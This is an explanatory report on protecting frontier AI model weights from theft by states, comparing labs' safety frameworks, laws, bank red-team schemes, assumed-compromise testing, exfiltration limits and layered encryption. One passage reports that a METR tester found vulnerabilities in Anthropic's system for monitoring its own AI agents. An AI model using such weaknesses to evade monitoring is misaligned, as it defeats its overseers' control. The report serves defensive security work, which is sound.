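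The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

For models that can automate AI research, the recommendation seems too weak for its stated aim. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves are "backed by top-tier states". But a leading state would probably make stealing such a model one of its first priorities, and SL5, not SL4, is meant to stop attacks of that priority.

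Anthropic's own plan at that point is to complete research projects that explore "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". The plan doesn't commit the company to reaching a particular level of security.

The policy requires an outside review of one of Anthropic's regular risk reports only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted in its public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

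Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have experience evaluating dangerous abilities in AI models, but it doesn't require experience in network security. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

Some outside review has taken place without being required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of Anthropic's February risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). That review covers the risk from AI that automates research, so it can't replace a test of whether spies could steal the model weights.

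In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet stop such attackers and says that no other frontier developer can either.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computing power at providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic blocks easier ways to copy or misuse its models.

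The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six, so an outside reader can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. There are good reasons not to publish such details, but an assessor would need to see them.

ai.rud.is also reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That was a real outside test, and Anthropic fixed some of the problems, but the system's main job is to catch misbehaving AI.

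### What other labs promise

Other leading labs give shorter descriptions of the attackers they have in mind. The table covers frameworks they published in 2025. Labs revise these documents often, so an assessor should check which version is in force.

| Lab and framework | Attackers its weight security should stop | Does that include states? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Doesn't name a class of attacker | Unclear |
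| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Those matching RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | Yes at SL4, which it recommends for models that can automate AI research |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Doesn't name a class of attacker | Unclear |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" | No |

OpenAI's framework calls for several layers of defence and regular checks by outside auditors. The company's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, lists access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, again without naming an attacker.

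The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its highest risk category, "Critical", even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an article on securing models that labs use internally, supports this principle but says the details are vague or missing. It also notes that a lab may never evaluate some of its internal models, and so may not notice that one needs stronger protection.

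Google DeepMind's levels are easier to interpret because RAND has defined them. But they are recommendations for models with particular abilities, and recommending SL4 doesn't show that Google has reached it.

Meta promises to protect the most dangerous models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that wording, Meta could decide that defending against states costs too much and still keep its promise.

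xAI's wording is the clearest of the four, since nobody could reasonably read it as a claim about states. None of the four frameworks reports the result of an outside team's attempt to steal weights.

### What laws and codes require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its final text, published in July 2025, doesn't name a RAND security level. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must set a security goal and specify which attackers it covers, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". States are covered only if they count as "expected". The Code doesn't specify whether they do, though a lab with a leading model would find it hard to argue that they don't.

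METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might fill this gap. For a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, the August draft uses SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. METR says that the Code doesn't prescribe SL3 and that the measures may not be enough. A hostile state would have an obvious use for such a model, and SL3 isn't designed to keep states out.

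The Code's security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. This exception is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a security level or require an independent audit.

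Its incident-reporting rules would also not cover most espionage. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a lab that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model might have no duty under that rule to report the theft.

SB 53 may do more to keep labs' claims accurate. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lab that exaggerates its protection against attacks by states could therefore be taking a legal risk.

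New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe protections against misuse and unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. Audits can show whether a lab keeps its promises, which publishing them can't. But if an auditor checks a lab only against its own framework, and that framework excludes attacks by states, a clean result is no evidence that the lab could withstand them.

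President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so it applies to all the labs discussed above. How much its audits reveal about state attacks will depend on what the auditors have to check.

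### Estimates of labs' security levels

Public estimates place the leading labs at about SL3 or slightly below. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, which he called his "informed guess". Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022.

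Ladish thought companies' own incentives might lead them to reach SL3, and some of them SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a lab at a disadvantage if it paid for SL5 and its competitors didn't. He stressed that he had no well-calibrated estimate of the cost.

Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* called the labs' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but gave no measurement. It noted that some of Anthropic's controls are closer to SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff devices, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but in the network, while SL4 requires limits built into the hardware.

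The article also cites several security lapses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed information about its Mythos Preview model and published the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key, which worked for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

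These lapses are weak evidence about weight theft. The contractors could query the model but didn't reach the weights, and a publishing mistake reveals little about how well a lab guards its most sensitive servers. Still, the April breach shows that people with far fewer resources than a state could use a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. They also got in through a supplier's platform, a route that a test limited to the lab's own network could easily miss.

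Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than either estimate, at least about Anthropic, because the company can inspect its own systems and has little reason to understate their security. It knows much less about its rivals, so its claim that no frontier developer can stop these attackers deserves less weight.

Even an accurate security level would leave out much of what determines a lab's exposure to attacks that only states can carry out. Two labs at SL3 could differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to a cable tap if one encrypted every transfer of weights between machines it controls and the other relied on its carrier's encryption.

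### What "tested against nation-state attackers" can mean

Security firms often imitate a particular state's hackers by copying techniques from published reports about them. This is a useful exercise, but a lab can easily describe it in a misleading way:

> "We have tested our defences against nation-state attackers."

No nation state took part. Readers could reasonably conclude that the lab had faced everything a state can do, and the sentence doesn't even reveal whether the defences held. An accurate claim about the same test might read:

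> "From March to May 2026, an outside firm attacked our office network and weight storage using published techniques of state hacking groups. The firm did not reach the weights, but it could not test cable tapping, secret orders to our providers, unpublished attacks on encryption or deliberately weakened products."

The longer sentence lets a customer see which systems the firm attacked and which kinds of attack it couldn't try. The customer should still ask how many testers took part, what access they started with, and whether the lab's defenders knew they were coming. It also matters whether the testers failed to reach the weights because the defences stopped them or because they ran out of time.

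## How can an assessment cover an attack it cannot carry out?

In an assumed-compromise test, the assessor supposes that a state's attack has worked, gives the testers what the state would have gained, and measures how far they get from there. For example, testers can't tap a transatlantic cable, but a lab can give them a readable copy of its own traffic and see what they do with it. The test measures how much damage would follow a successful attack, which is what a lab can do most about, but not how likely the attack is to succeed.

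The whole assessment has six steps:

1. List the state-only avenues that apply to the lab, using a map of its providers and the governments that can reach them.
2. For each avenue, write down exactly what a state would hold if it succeeded, such as a week of readable traffic from one link.
3. Give the testers that and nothing more, and log when they received it.
4. Set them a target, usually a dummy file that the lab stores and guards exactly like real weights.
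5. Record how far they get, how long each step takes, what stops them and whether the lab's defenders notice.
6. Inspect designs and records to cover whatever the testers can't try.

### How bank regulators use "leg-ups"

Financial regulators already run similar tests. British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, and the European Central Bank maintains a framework called TIBER-EU. In both, hired testers imitate the methods of particular attackers on a bank's live systems, and only a small group inside the bank knows about the test.

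The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, normally about every three years. A threat intelligence company works out who might attack the bank and how, and the testers then try to reach agreed targets, called flags. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or a connection to its internal network, to let them try the next stage. The ECB explains that real attackers may have months to prepare and may ignore the moral, ethical and legal limits that bind testers.

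Several rules keep leg-ups from distorting the result:

- The testers list the leg-ups they may need before the test starts. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), they must state what each one involves, who will grant it, by what deadline and through what procedure.
- They receive one only if they can't advance on their own and have no other reasonable option.
- The bank's control team and the test manager, who works for the authority overseeing the test, must both approve it.
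- The final report lists every leg-up, along with the flags that the testers did and didn't reach.

Banks can also give the threat intelligence company information in advance. The ECB asks that this be information an advanced attacker, with more time and no legal or ethical constraints, could have obtained. The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, also covers which leg-ups to avoid.

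CBEST testers call the same practice "de-chaining", because it removes one step from the chain of attack. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires them to agree it with the regulator and record it in their report. At the end, they also give an opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time and resources.

Some attacks are off limits for legal or ethical reasons. A bank may let CBEST testers reach a position from which they could launch such an attack and then stop, though the Bank of England accepts that this has less impact than a full test. CBEST also requires the testing company to tell the regulator if it suspects that the bank has left vulnerable systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a positive report.

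The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments, in which testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The attackers they most often imitated included highly capable states, but many of the weaknesses the testers exploited were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, help desks didn't check who was calling, and some firms had no effective barrier between their development and live systems. The summary pools all 13 firms, so a few badly defended ones could account for many of the successes. It still suggests that a state that gets inside by means only a state has may be able to go further with common methods.

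Labs would have to change the bank method in two ways. First, a bank's testers usually try a step before asking for help with it, but a lab's testers can't lawfully attempt the state's first step, so they should be given its result at the start. Second, an outside authority must approve any help a bank's testers receive. Most AI labs have no equivalent authority, so the assessor should choose what the testers are given, because the lab could pick something harmless.

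### Giving testers a state's starting position

To imitate a state that has tapped a link and can decrypt its traffic, the lab's engineers record a week of traffic and decrypt it with keys they already hold. They include a transfer of dummy weights in the recording and remove customers' messages, which the testers have no right to read. The testers search the rest for files, passwords and access tokens (temporary codes that let a program log in), and try to use what they find. They may be able to log in to another system with a password that nobody has changed for a year, but not with a token that expired after an hour.

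The timing should match the attack. A state can read traffic on an unencrypted line immediately, but a state that needs a quantum computer to decrypt today's traffic will read it years later. The assessor can give the recorded traffic to one team the same day and to another team three months later. If the second team can't use it, changing passwords protects the lab against slow decryption but perhaps not against fast decryption.

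A secret order to a cloud company could give a state an administrator's access. The company may refuse to let testers use its real administration tools, because other customers depend on the same systems. In that case, the lab can rent whole machines, install a copy of its own software and give the testers control of the layer underneath, where the cloud company's administrators would work. The testers then try to copy the memory of a running machine, duplicate its disks and get the lab's key server to release a key. If the lab uses confidential computing, the key server should refuse, since a machine the testers have altered shouldn't be able to produce a valid attestation. The copy won't include the cloud company's internal tools, so the assessor should also ask what its administrators can do that the testers couldn't.

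Testers can use a valid signing key in place of a forged certificate like the one that let Flame pose as a Windows update. The lab creates a temporary key, sets its machines to trust it and gives it to the testers. They sign a harmless program that only reports where it has run, then try to get the lab's machines to install it. The assessor counts the machines that do and checks whether anything besides the signature could have stopped the program, such as a second person's approval or a list of expected releases. The lab must then remove the key from every machine, or a real attacker could use it to get in. The ECB likewise expects the testers and the threat intelligence company to work with the bank being tested to delete or change any passwords and keys that the test compromised.

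To simulate a hidden flaw in an encryption product, the testers receive the product's secret keys and try to get past the remaining protections. At least one exercise should combine two avenues of attack, because a state that holds an encrypted backup may get the key from somewhere else.

The lab's security staff shouldn't know about any of this in advance. They could not notice the state's first step, but they might notice a stolen password in use or an unfamiliar program on 50 machines. TIBER-EU tests end with an exercise in which testers and defenders reconstruct the attack together, and a lab could use the same kind of exercise to find out which of the later steps its staff noticed.

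A lab can pass a test that assumes the attacker has already succeeded, because the testers receive only what the avenue of attack yields, not the weights themselves. A well-defended lab can limit what the testers can do next. The results below are for two invented labs.

| What the testers receive | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| A week of decrypted traffic from one link | They find a complete copy of the dummy weights | They find staff messages and expired tokens, while a second layer of encryption still protects the weights |
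| A cloud administrator's access | They copy the weights from memory on the first day | The key server refuses to release the key, and an alarm goes off |
| A valid signing key | 400 machines install their program | One test machine installs it, and an engineer asks where it came from |

Both labs might have passed the same ordinary penetration test. CBEST and TIBER-EU do not give a pass or fail, and an assessor of AI labs has good reason to follow them, because how far the testers get is more informative than a pass or fail result.

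The objection holds for some scenarios. If a foreign government controls a building where model weights are unprotected in memory, any lab would lose them, and weeks of testing would reveal nothing new. The useful response is to decide which models the lab should send there.

### What to check in the designs

Testers can show what happens if an algorithm fails, but they can't tell the lab which algorithms it depends on. For that, the assessor needs an inventory of every place where the lab uses encryption. Each entry should record:

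- the algorithm and the length of its keys
- the software library and the random number generator
- where any fixed constants came from
- who holds the keys and who could be forced to hand them over
- which other systems would fail if this one did

Since 2022, American federal agencies have had to compile a narrower list, covering systems whose encryption a quantum computer could break. The assessor can start with a lab's written records, but a forgotten machine won't appear in them, so the assessor should also record the opening messages of the lab's connections and compare the algorithms listed in them with the inventory.

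Assessors need to use some judgement about where constants come from. P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves, has constants calculated from a number that the NSA supplied without explaining its choice. Nobody has published a weakness resulting from this, and banning the curve would disrupt many products. Curve25519, another popular curve, uses the smallest number that meets a set of published conditions, which leaves much less room for a hidden choice. A sensible assessor would mark the constants of P-256 as unexplained and look for places where the curve is the only protection for something valuable.

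Another check is how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, require a physical limit on this rate. The limit is built into hardware so that it still works if an intruder takes over the software or nobody notices the theft. The time needed to steal a model is then:

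time = size of the weights ÷ highest outgoing rate

The table applies this to the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example. A thief who accepts some loss of quality could first shrink it to half a terabyte by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
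| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

Even 1 megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, so a strict limit can leave room for research. Thiergart and colleagues note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that staff need. The assessor should base the calculation on the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want. Someone with full administrator rights should also try to raise the limit, because an intruder could do whatever that person manages.

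The limit works well against a remote intruder, including a cloud company's administrator acting under a secret order. It doesn't stop anyone from physically removing a disk, and it can't protect a 32-byte key, which would get out in under three milliseconds even at the slowest rate in the table. Before giving the lab much credit for the limit, the assessor therefore has to find out whether there are encrypted copies outside the protected systems that a stolen key could open.

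### When two layers share a flaw

No assessor can rule out a secret break in an encryption product, but a lab can encrypt its data so that breaking one product does not expose it. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets American agencies protect classified data with commercial products if they use two layers of encryption. Thiergart and colleagues apply the NSA's "Rule of Two" to the lines between a lab's sites, requiring data to pass through at least two encryption devices, one after the other, from different manufacturers.

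Using different manufacturers protects the lab against a mistake in one company's hardware, software or handling of keys. It doesn't help if both devices depend on the same flawed algorithm. For example, two companies' certified products could once have both included Dual EC and generated predictable keys. Most commercial devices today use AES, so a secret break of AES might defeat the encryption in both layers.

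The assessor should look for anything the layers share, such as a software library, a chip, a random number generator, an administrator's account or a key store. The two manufacturers may also answer to the same government. Some of this is easy to test. For example, testers who are given the administrator's password for the outer device can try it on the inner one.

Suppose each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

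0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent

Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a single flaw that opens both. The layers can then fail together because of that flaw or, in the other 95 percent of cases, separately:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0595, or about 6 percent

The shared flaw makes both layers about six times as likely to fail together. If the 5 percent is instead included in each layer's original 10 percent, the chance that both fail is still about 5.3 percent.

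RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5. The same calculation shows that the protection these layers provide depends heavily on whether they are independent.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 5.95% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.01% |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 5.00% |

When the layers can share a flaw, going from two layers to eight lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. Keeping two layers but halving the chance of a shared flaw lowers the risk to about 3.5 percent. An assessor who counts eight layers without checking what they share could therefore report a risk millions of times too low.

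A lab can often make its layers more different easily. One layer could set up its keys with the usual hybrid exchange. The other could also use a random secret that an employee carries between the sites, a method that the internet standard RFC 8784 describes for VPNs. A state that learned to break both halves of the hybrid would still lack the secret.

Diversity can also lead to wrong settings because it adds complexity, according to a NIST warning that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. Two devices that nobody on the staff fully understands may protect the lab less than one that the staff does.

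### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues' draft is the most detailed public attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it says that labs' current best practices fall short of SL5 and that labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

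The first version, from March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and adds them to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Several apply directly to the four avenues:

| Avenue | What the draft requires | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping cables | Weights stay in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each in one building. Any transfer too large for the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted disks. | The limit itself, which each lab sets |
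| Ordering a provider to help | AI chips must keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt data sent between chips and resist tampering. | Whether such chips will be available in time |
| Breaking encryption | Links between sites need two encryption devices from different manufacturers. | Whether even this can protect a long-distance link from a state |
| Weakened products | Labs must keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect hardware and test samples of AI chips before accepting them. | Whether inspectors can find a carefully hidden flaw |

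Moving weights on disks removes the most valuable thing a cable tap could collect. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it could prevent labs from training one model across several distant sites. They suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of disks a day, though they call the idea speculative.

The network that holds the weights also has no outside connections, so a lab couldn't serve customers directly from it. The standard is mainly intended for a lab close to fully automated AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. If a lab runs the same model in a dozen commercial data centres, meeting the standard at one research site would leave the other copies exposed.

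Current chips don't meet the requirements either. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for part of their protection, and that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Labs need to raise this with manufacturers years ahead, because nobody can add the missing features to a finished chip.

The draft leaves several gaps that a government might have to fill:

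- **Vetting staff.** Private companies can interview employees and references, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the most capable states. Labs may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws.
- **Encryption devices.** The draft requires devices certified to the third of four levels in an American government standard. The NSA certifies stronger "Type 1" devices for government and its contractors, and the draft leaves open whether a lab needs them.
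- **Approving buildings.** The rules for secure rooms come from American intelligence agencies, but under the draft a lab's own security chief would certify them. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that provides meaningful assurance.
- **Trusted chips.** An American programme approves suppliers of chips for sensitive government work, but private companies can't normally use it unless they have a government contract.

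An assessor can already use much of the draft as a checklist, because it is easy to see whether two devices come from different companies or whether a cable leaves an enclave. But the draft doesn't specify the limit on outgoing data or how often labs must test it. A lab could set a limit high enough to let the whole model out in an afternoon and still say it has one, so the assessor's report should state what the limit is.

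### What a passed test proves

Suppose a lab has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights through paths that private testers can try, and a 10 percent chance of losing them through state-only paths. If the two are independent, the lab keeps its weights only if both hold:

total risk = 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.28, or 28 percent

The lab now hires testers who would find an open path, if one exists, 80 percent of the time. They find nothing. There was a 20 percent chance of an open path and a 20 percent chance that the testers would miss it, which makes 4 percent. There was an 80 percent chance that no path was open. The chance that one is open after the lab passes is therefore:

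0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.80) = 0.048, or about 4.8 percent

Passing the assessment reduces the testable risk by roughly three quarters but leaves the state-only risk unchanged, so the total falls to about 14 percent.

| Stage | Testable paths | State-only paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| After passing one test | 4.8% | 10% | 14.3% |
| After passing two | 1.0% | 10% | 10.9% |
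| After passing three | 0.2% | 10% | 10.2% |

More tests of this kind cannot bring the total below 10 percent, however many are run. The later rows are also optimistic, because they assume each team has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. A second team with the same training and tools would probably overlook many of the same things.

Assumed-compromise testing can lower the 10 percent, but only if the lab fixes the weaknesses the tests reveal. Suppose the 10 percent combines a 20 percent chance that a state succeeds with its first step, such as getting a cloud company's help, and a 50 percent chance that it then reaches the weights. The lab can do little about the first chance. But if its fixes cut the second to 10 percent, the state-only risk falls from 10 to 2 percent, and the total risk after one passed ordinary test falls from 14.3 to about 6.7 percent.

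All these probabilities are invented, and an assessor's real ones would be partly guesswork too. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often a secret order leads to stolen weights, so a figure such as 14.3 percent looks far more certain than it is. An assessor who can only place the state-only risk between 2 and 30 percent should report a total of between about 7 and 33 percent after one passed test, even though a range that wide is awkward to publish.

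Rough numbers can be good enough for a decision. Suppose the lab in the example can afford either a second ordinary test or repairs that cut the state-only risk by four fifths. The repairs reduce the total risk more than the test does as long as the state-only risk is above about 5 percent. The lab's managers only have to agree on whether it is above that level, not on whether it is 10 or 25 percent.

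The calculation also shows that, whatever the figures, passing a test that doesn't cover state-only attacks can't reduce the risk from them. An assessor who distrusts the figures can leave them out of the report and still state this conclusion.

### Writing the result

Engineers who must show that a reactor or aircraft is safe often state a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions it rests on. An assessor of a lab can do the same and add the residual risk, meaning what could still go wrong after all the checks. The example below concerns one link at an invented lab.

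| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A state that recorded all traffic between the lab's two data centres from March to May 2026 cannot recover the weights of Model M from it unless it can defeat both layers of encryption. |
| Evidence | We recorded the transfer of a dummy file and found no readable part of it. We gave five testers the keys to the outer layer, and in six weeks they did not get through the inner one. We confirmed that different companies made the two devices and that the devices share no encryption library. |
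| Assumptions | AES is sound. The devices delete each connection's keys after use. No government has made both manufacturers weaken their products. |
| Residual risk | A secret break of AES could expose every recording. We could not tell whether anyone has tapped the line. Before March, the lab sent earlier models over this link with only one layer, and we did not assess those transfers. |

The claim specifies what the lab is protecting, what the attacker can do and the period the claim covers, so someone could later show it to be false. "Our network is secure against states" would be much harder to check. The evidence includes the help the testers received, following the ECB's rule on leg-ups. Otherwise, a reader might think the testers had broken through the outer layer themselves.

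For each assumption, the lab needs to name someone to monitor it and specify an event that would require reopening the assessment. The claim may no longer hold if, for example, researchers publish a serious attack on AES or one device manufacturer buys the other. The lab also needs a separate claim for each avenue of attack, since this one doesn't cover what a cloud administrator could access.

Labs have good reason to keep some of this confidential, such as the model numbers of their devices or the route of a cable. They have less reason to hide the residual risk, because every capable intelligence service already knows that cable taps and secret orders exist. A public summary should state the claim and the residual risk together, so that nobody can easily quote one without the other.

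Readers also need to know how thoroughly someone checked each claim. Financial auditors offer two levels of assurance. For "limited" assurance, they report that nothing they saw suggests the accounts are wrong. For "reasonable" assurance, they do much more work and give a positive opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, proposes a similar scale for AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels that range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

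The proposal calls for independent, expert auditors with deep and secure access to the company's information, and examines the risks of letting companies pay for their own audits. Banks tested under CBEST also hire their own testers, but they choose from a list of accredited firms and do so under a regulator's supervision. An AI lab that chooses and pays its assessor without either safeguard should get less credit for the result.

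An assurance level describes how well someone checked a claim, not how much the claim covers, so giving the whole lab one level would be misleading. In the example, an auditor who had inspected both encryption devices could justify a high level for the claim that different companies made them. The claim that AES is sound should have no level, because an auditor could not check it even with full access to the lab.

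## Can government agencies do the testing instead?

Intelligence agencies could tell an AI lab things that no private tester knows, such as whether they can already break its encryption. But so far American and British agencies mostly test what AI models can do, and as far as the public record shows, none regularly tests whether a spy could steal those models. An agency that also carries out such attacks has reasons to keep its best findings secret.

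### What agencies test now

News reports about "government AI testing" almost always refer to tests of a model's abilities, which show how much harm it could do in the wrong hands. To learn how hard the model would be to steal, an agency would also have to test the lab's defences, including who can get into the server room.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main American tester of AI models. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models and some on versions with weaker safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a task force under CAISI that includes the NSA and examines cyberattacks and biological and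 chemical weapons. A Georgetown University analyst told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies.

CAISI has occasionally tested products for security flaws. OpenAI said in 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over the computer the agent was using. This testing was useful to customers but had little to do with protecting model weights.

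Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Meserole told Congress that a version of GPT-5.5 had completed an attack on a complex practice network that the institute built.

The NSA gained a role in testing this year. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and lets the NSA's director decide which models are advanced enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In August, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The deputy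 director also didn't say whether early access had begun, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

These tests can increase the risk of theft. ExecutiveGov mentions running the model inside a government-controlled environment as one form of access, which would create another copy for spies to steal. Government networks are not always safer than a lab's. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported, citing an official, that Anthropic's model had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours during an authorised exercise. A senator said the model "broke into almost all" of the classified systems, but the official cautioned that finding a flaw didn't mean the model could exploit it that quickly.

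Some agencies do test defences, mostly those of other organisations:

- **CISA** sends red teams to federal agencies and to companies that run critical infrastructure, if they agree. In 2023, one of its teams broke into a federal agency whose defenders had no warning and went unnoticed for about five months. CISA ended some of its red team contracts in 2025 but said the work would continue.
- **The Pentagon** has red teams that the NSA certifies, which test military systems. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* noted that Congress planned to stop it from eliminating key ones.
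- **The NSA** offers defence contractors free automated penetration tests, which look for ordinary weaknesses. Its AI Security Center has lately supplied expertise for putting commercial models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.
- **Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)** is part of GCHQ. It publishes advice, helps with serious incidents and approves private firms to test government systems.

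An AI lab could ask any of them for help. CISA's team would probably be easiest to get, but it relies on the same legal permission and broadly the same methods as a good private firm.

### What an intelligence agency could add

Even the NSA can't reproduce everything other states can do. It can't order a Chinese supplier to cooperate under Chinese law, and an order under American law wouldn't show how the supplier would respond to one from the Chinese government. But the NSA could know from its own spying that the supplier has already helped Chinese intelligence.

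The agency could help in a similar way with the other avenues. It might know that a foreign intelligence service taps a particular cable route. It could try unpublished methods on a recording of the lab's encrypted traffic, or compare the lab's routers with implants it has found elsewhere. An assumed-compromise test can give private testers the access such an attack would gain, but it can't show which of these attacks are realistic. An agency that shared that knowledge would help the lab spend its money on the right repairs.

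### What the law provides, and what remains a proposal

| Measure | What it offers for labs' security | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI security playbook bills | NSA advice on protecting advanced AI, drawing on visits to labs | Introduced in June and November 2025; neither had become law by early 2026 |
| Defence act for 2026, Section 6601 | NSA guidance against theft and sabotage by states | Law since December 2025 |
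| Defence act for 2026, Section 1513 | Security rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers | Law since December 2025 |
| National security memo NSPM-11 | Security partnerships with willing companies | Signed in June 2026 |
| Intelligence bill for 2027 | A larger NSA AI Security Center | Approved by a House committee in July 2026 |
| Nevo's national effort towards SL5 | Attacks on AI systems by intelligence agencies every three months | Proposal |

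PolicyRisk's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* summarises the House version of the playbook bill. NSA staff would interview developers, review their documents and visit their facilities, then publish an unclassified set of best practices. These steps do not include testing, though a facility visit can reveal a lot.

Part of the idea became law in another form. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the law, which requires the NSA's director to identify weaknesses in advanced AI and ways to protect it from hostile states. The director may work with companies "on a voluntary basis" and may keep the guidance classified. The section sets no deadline, doesn't mention visits and gives the NSA no power to test a lab.

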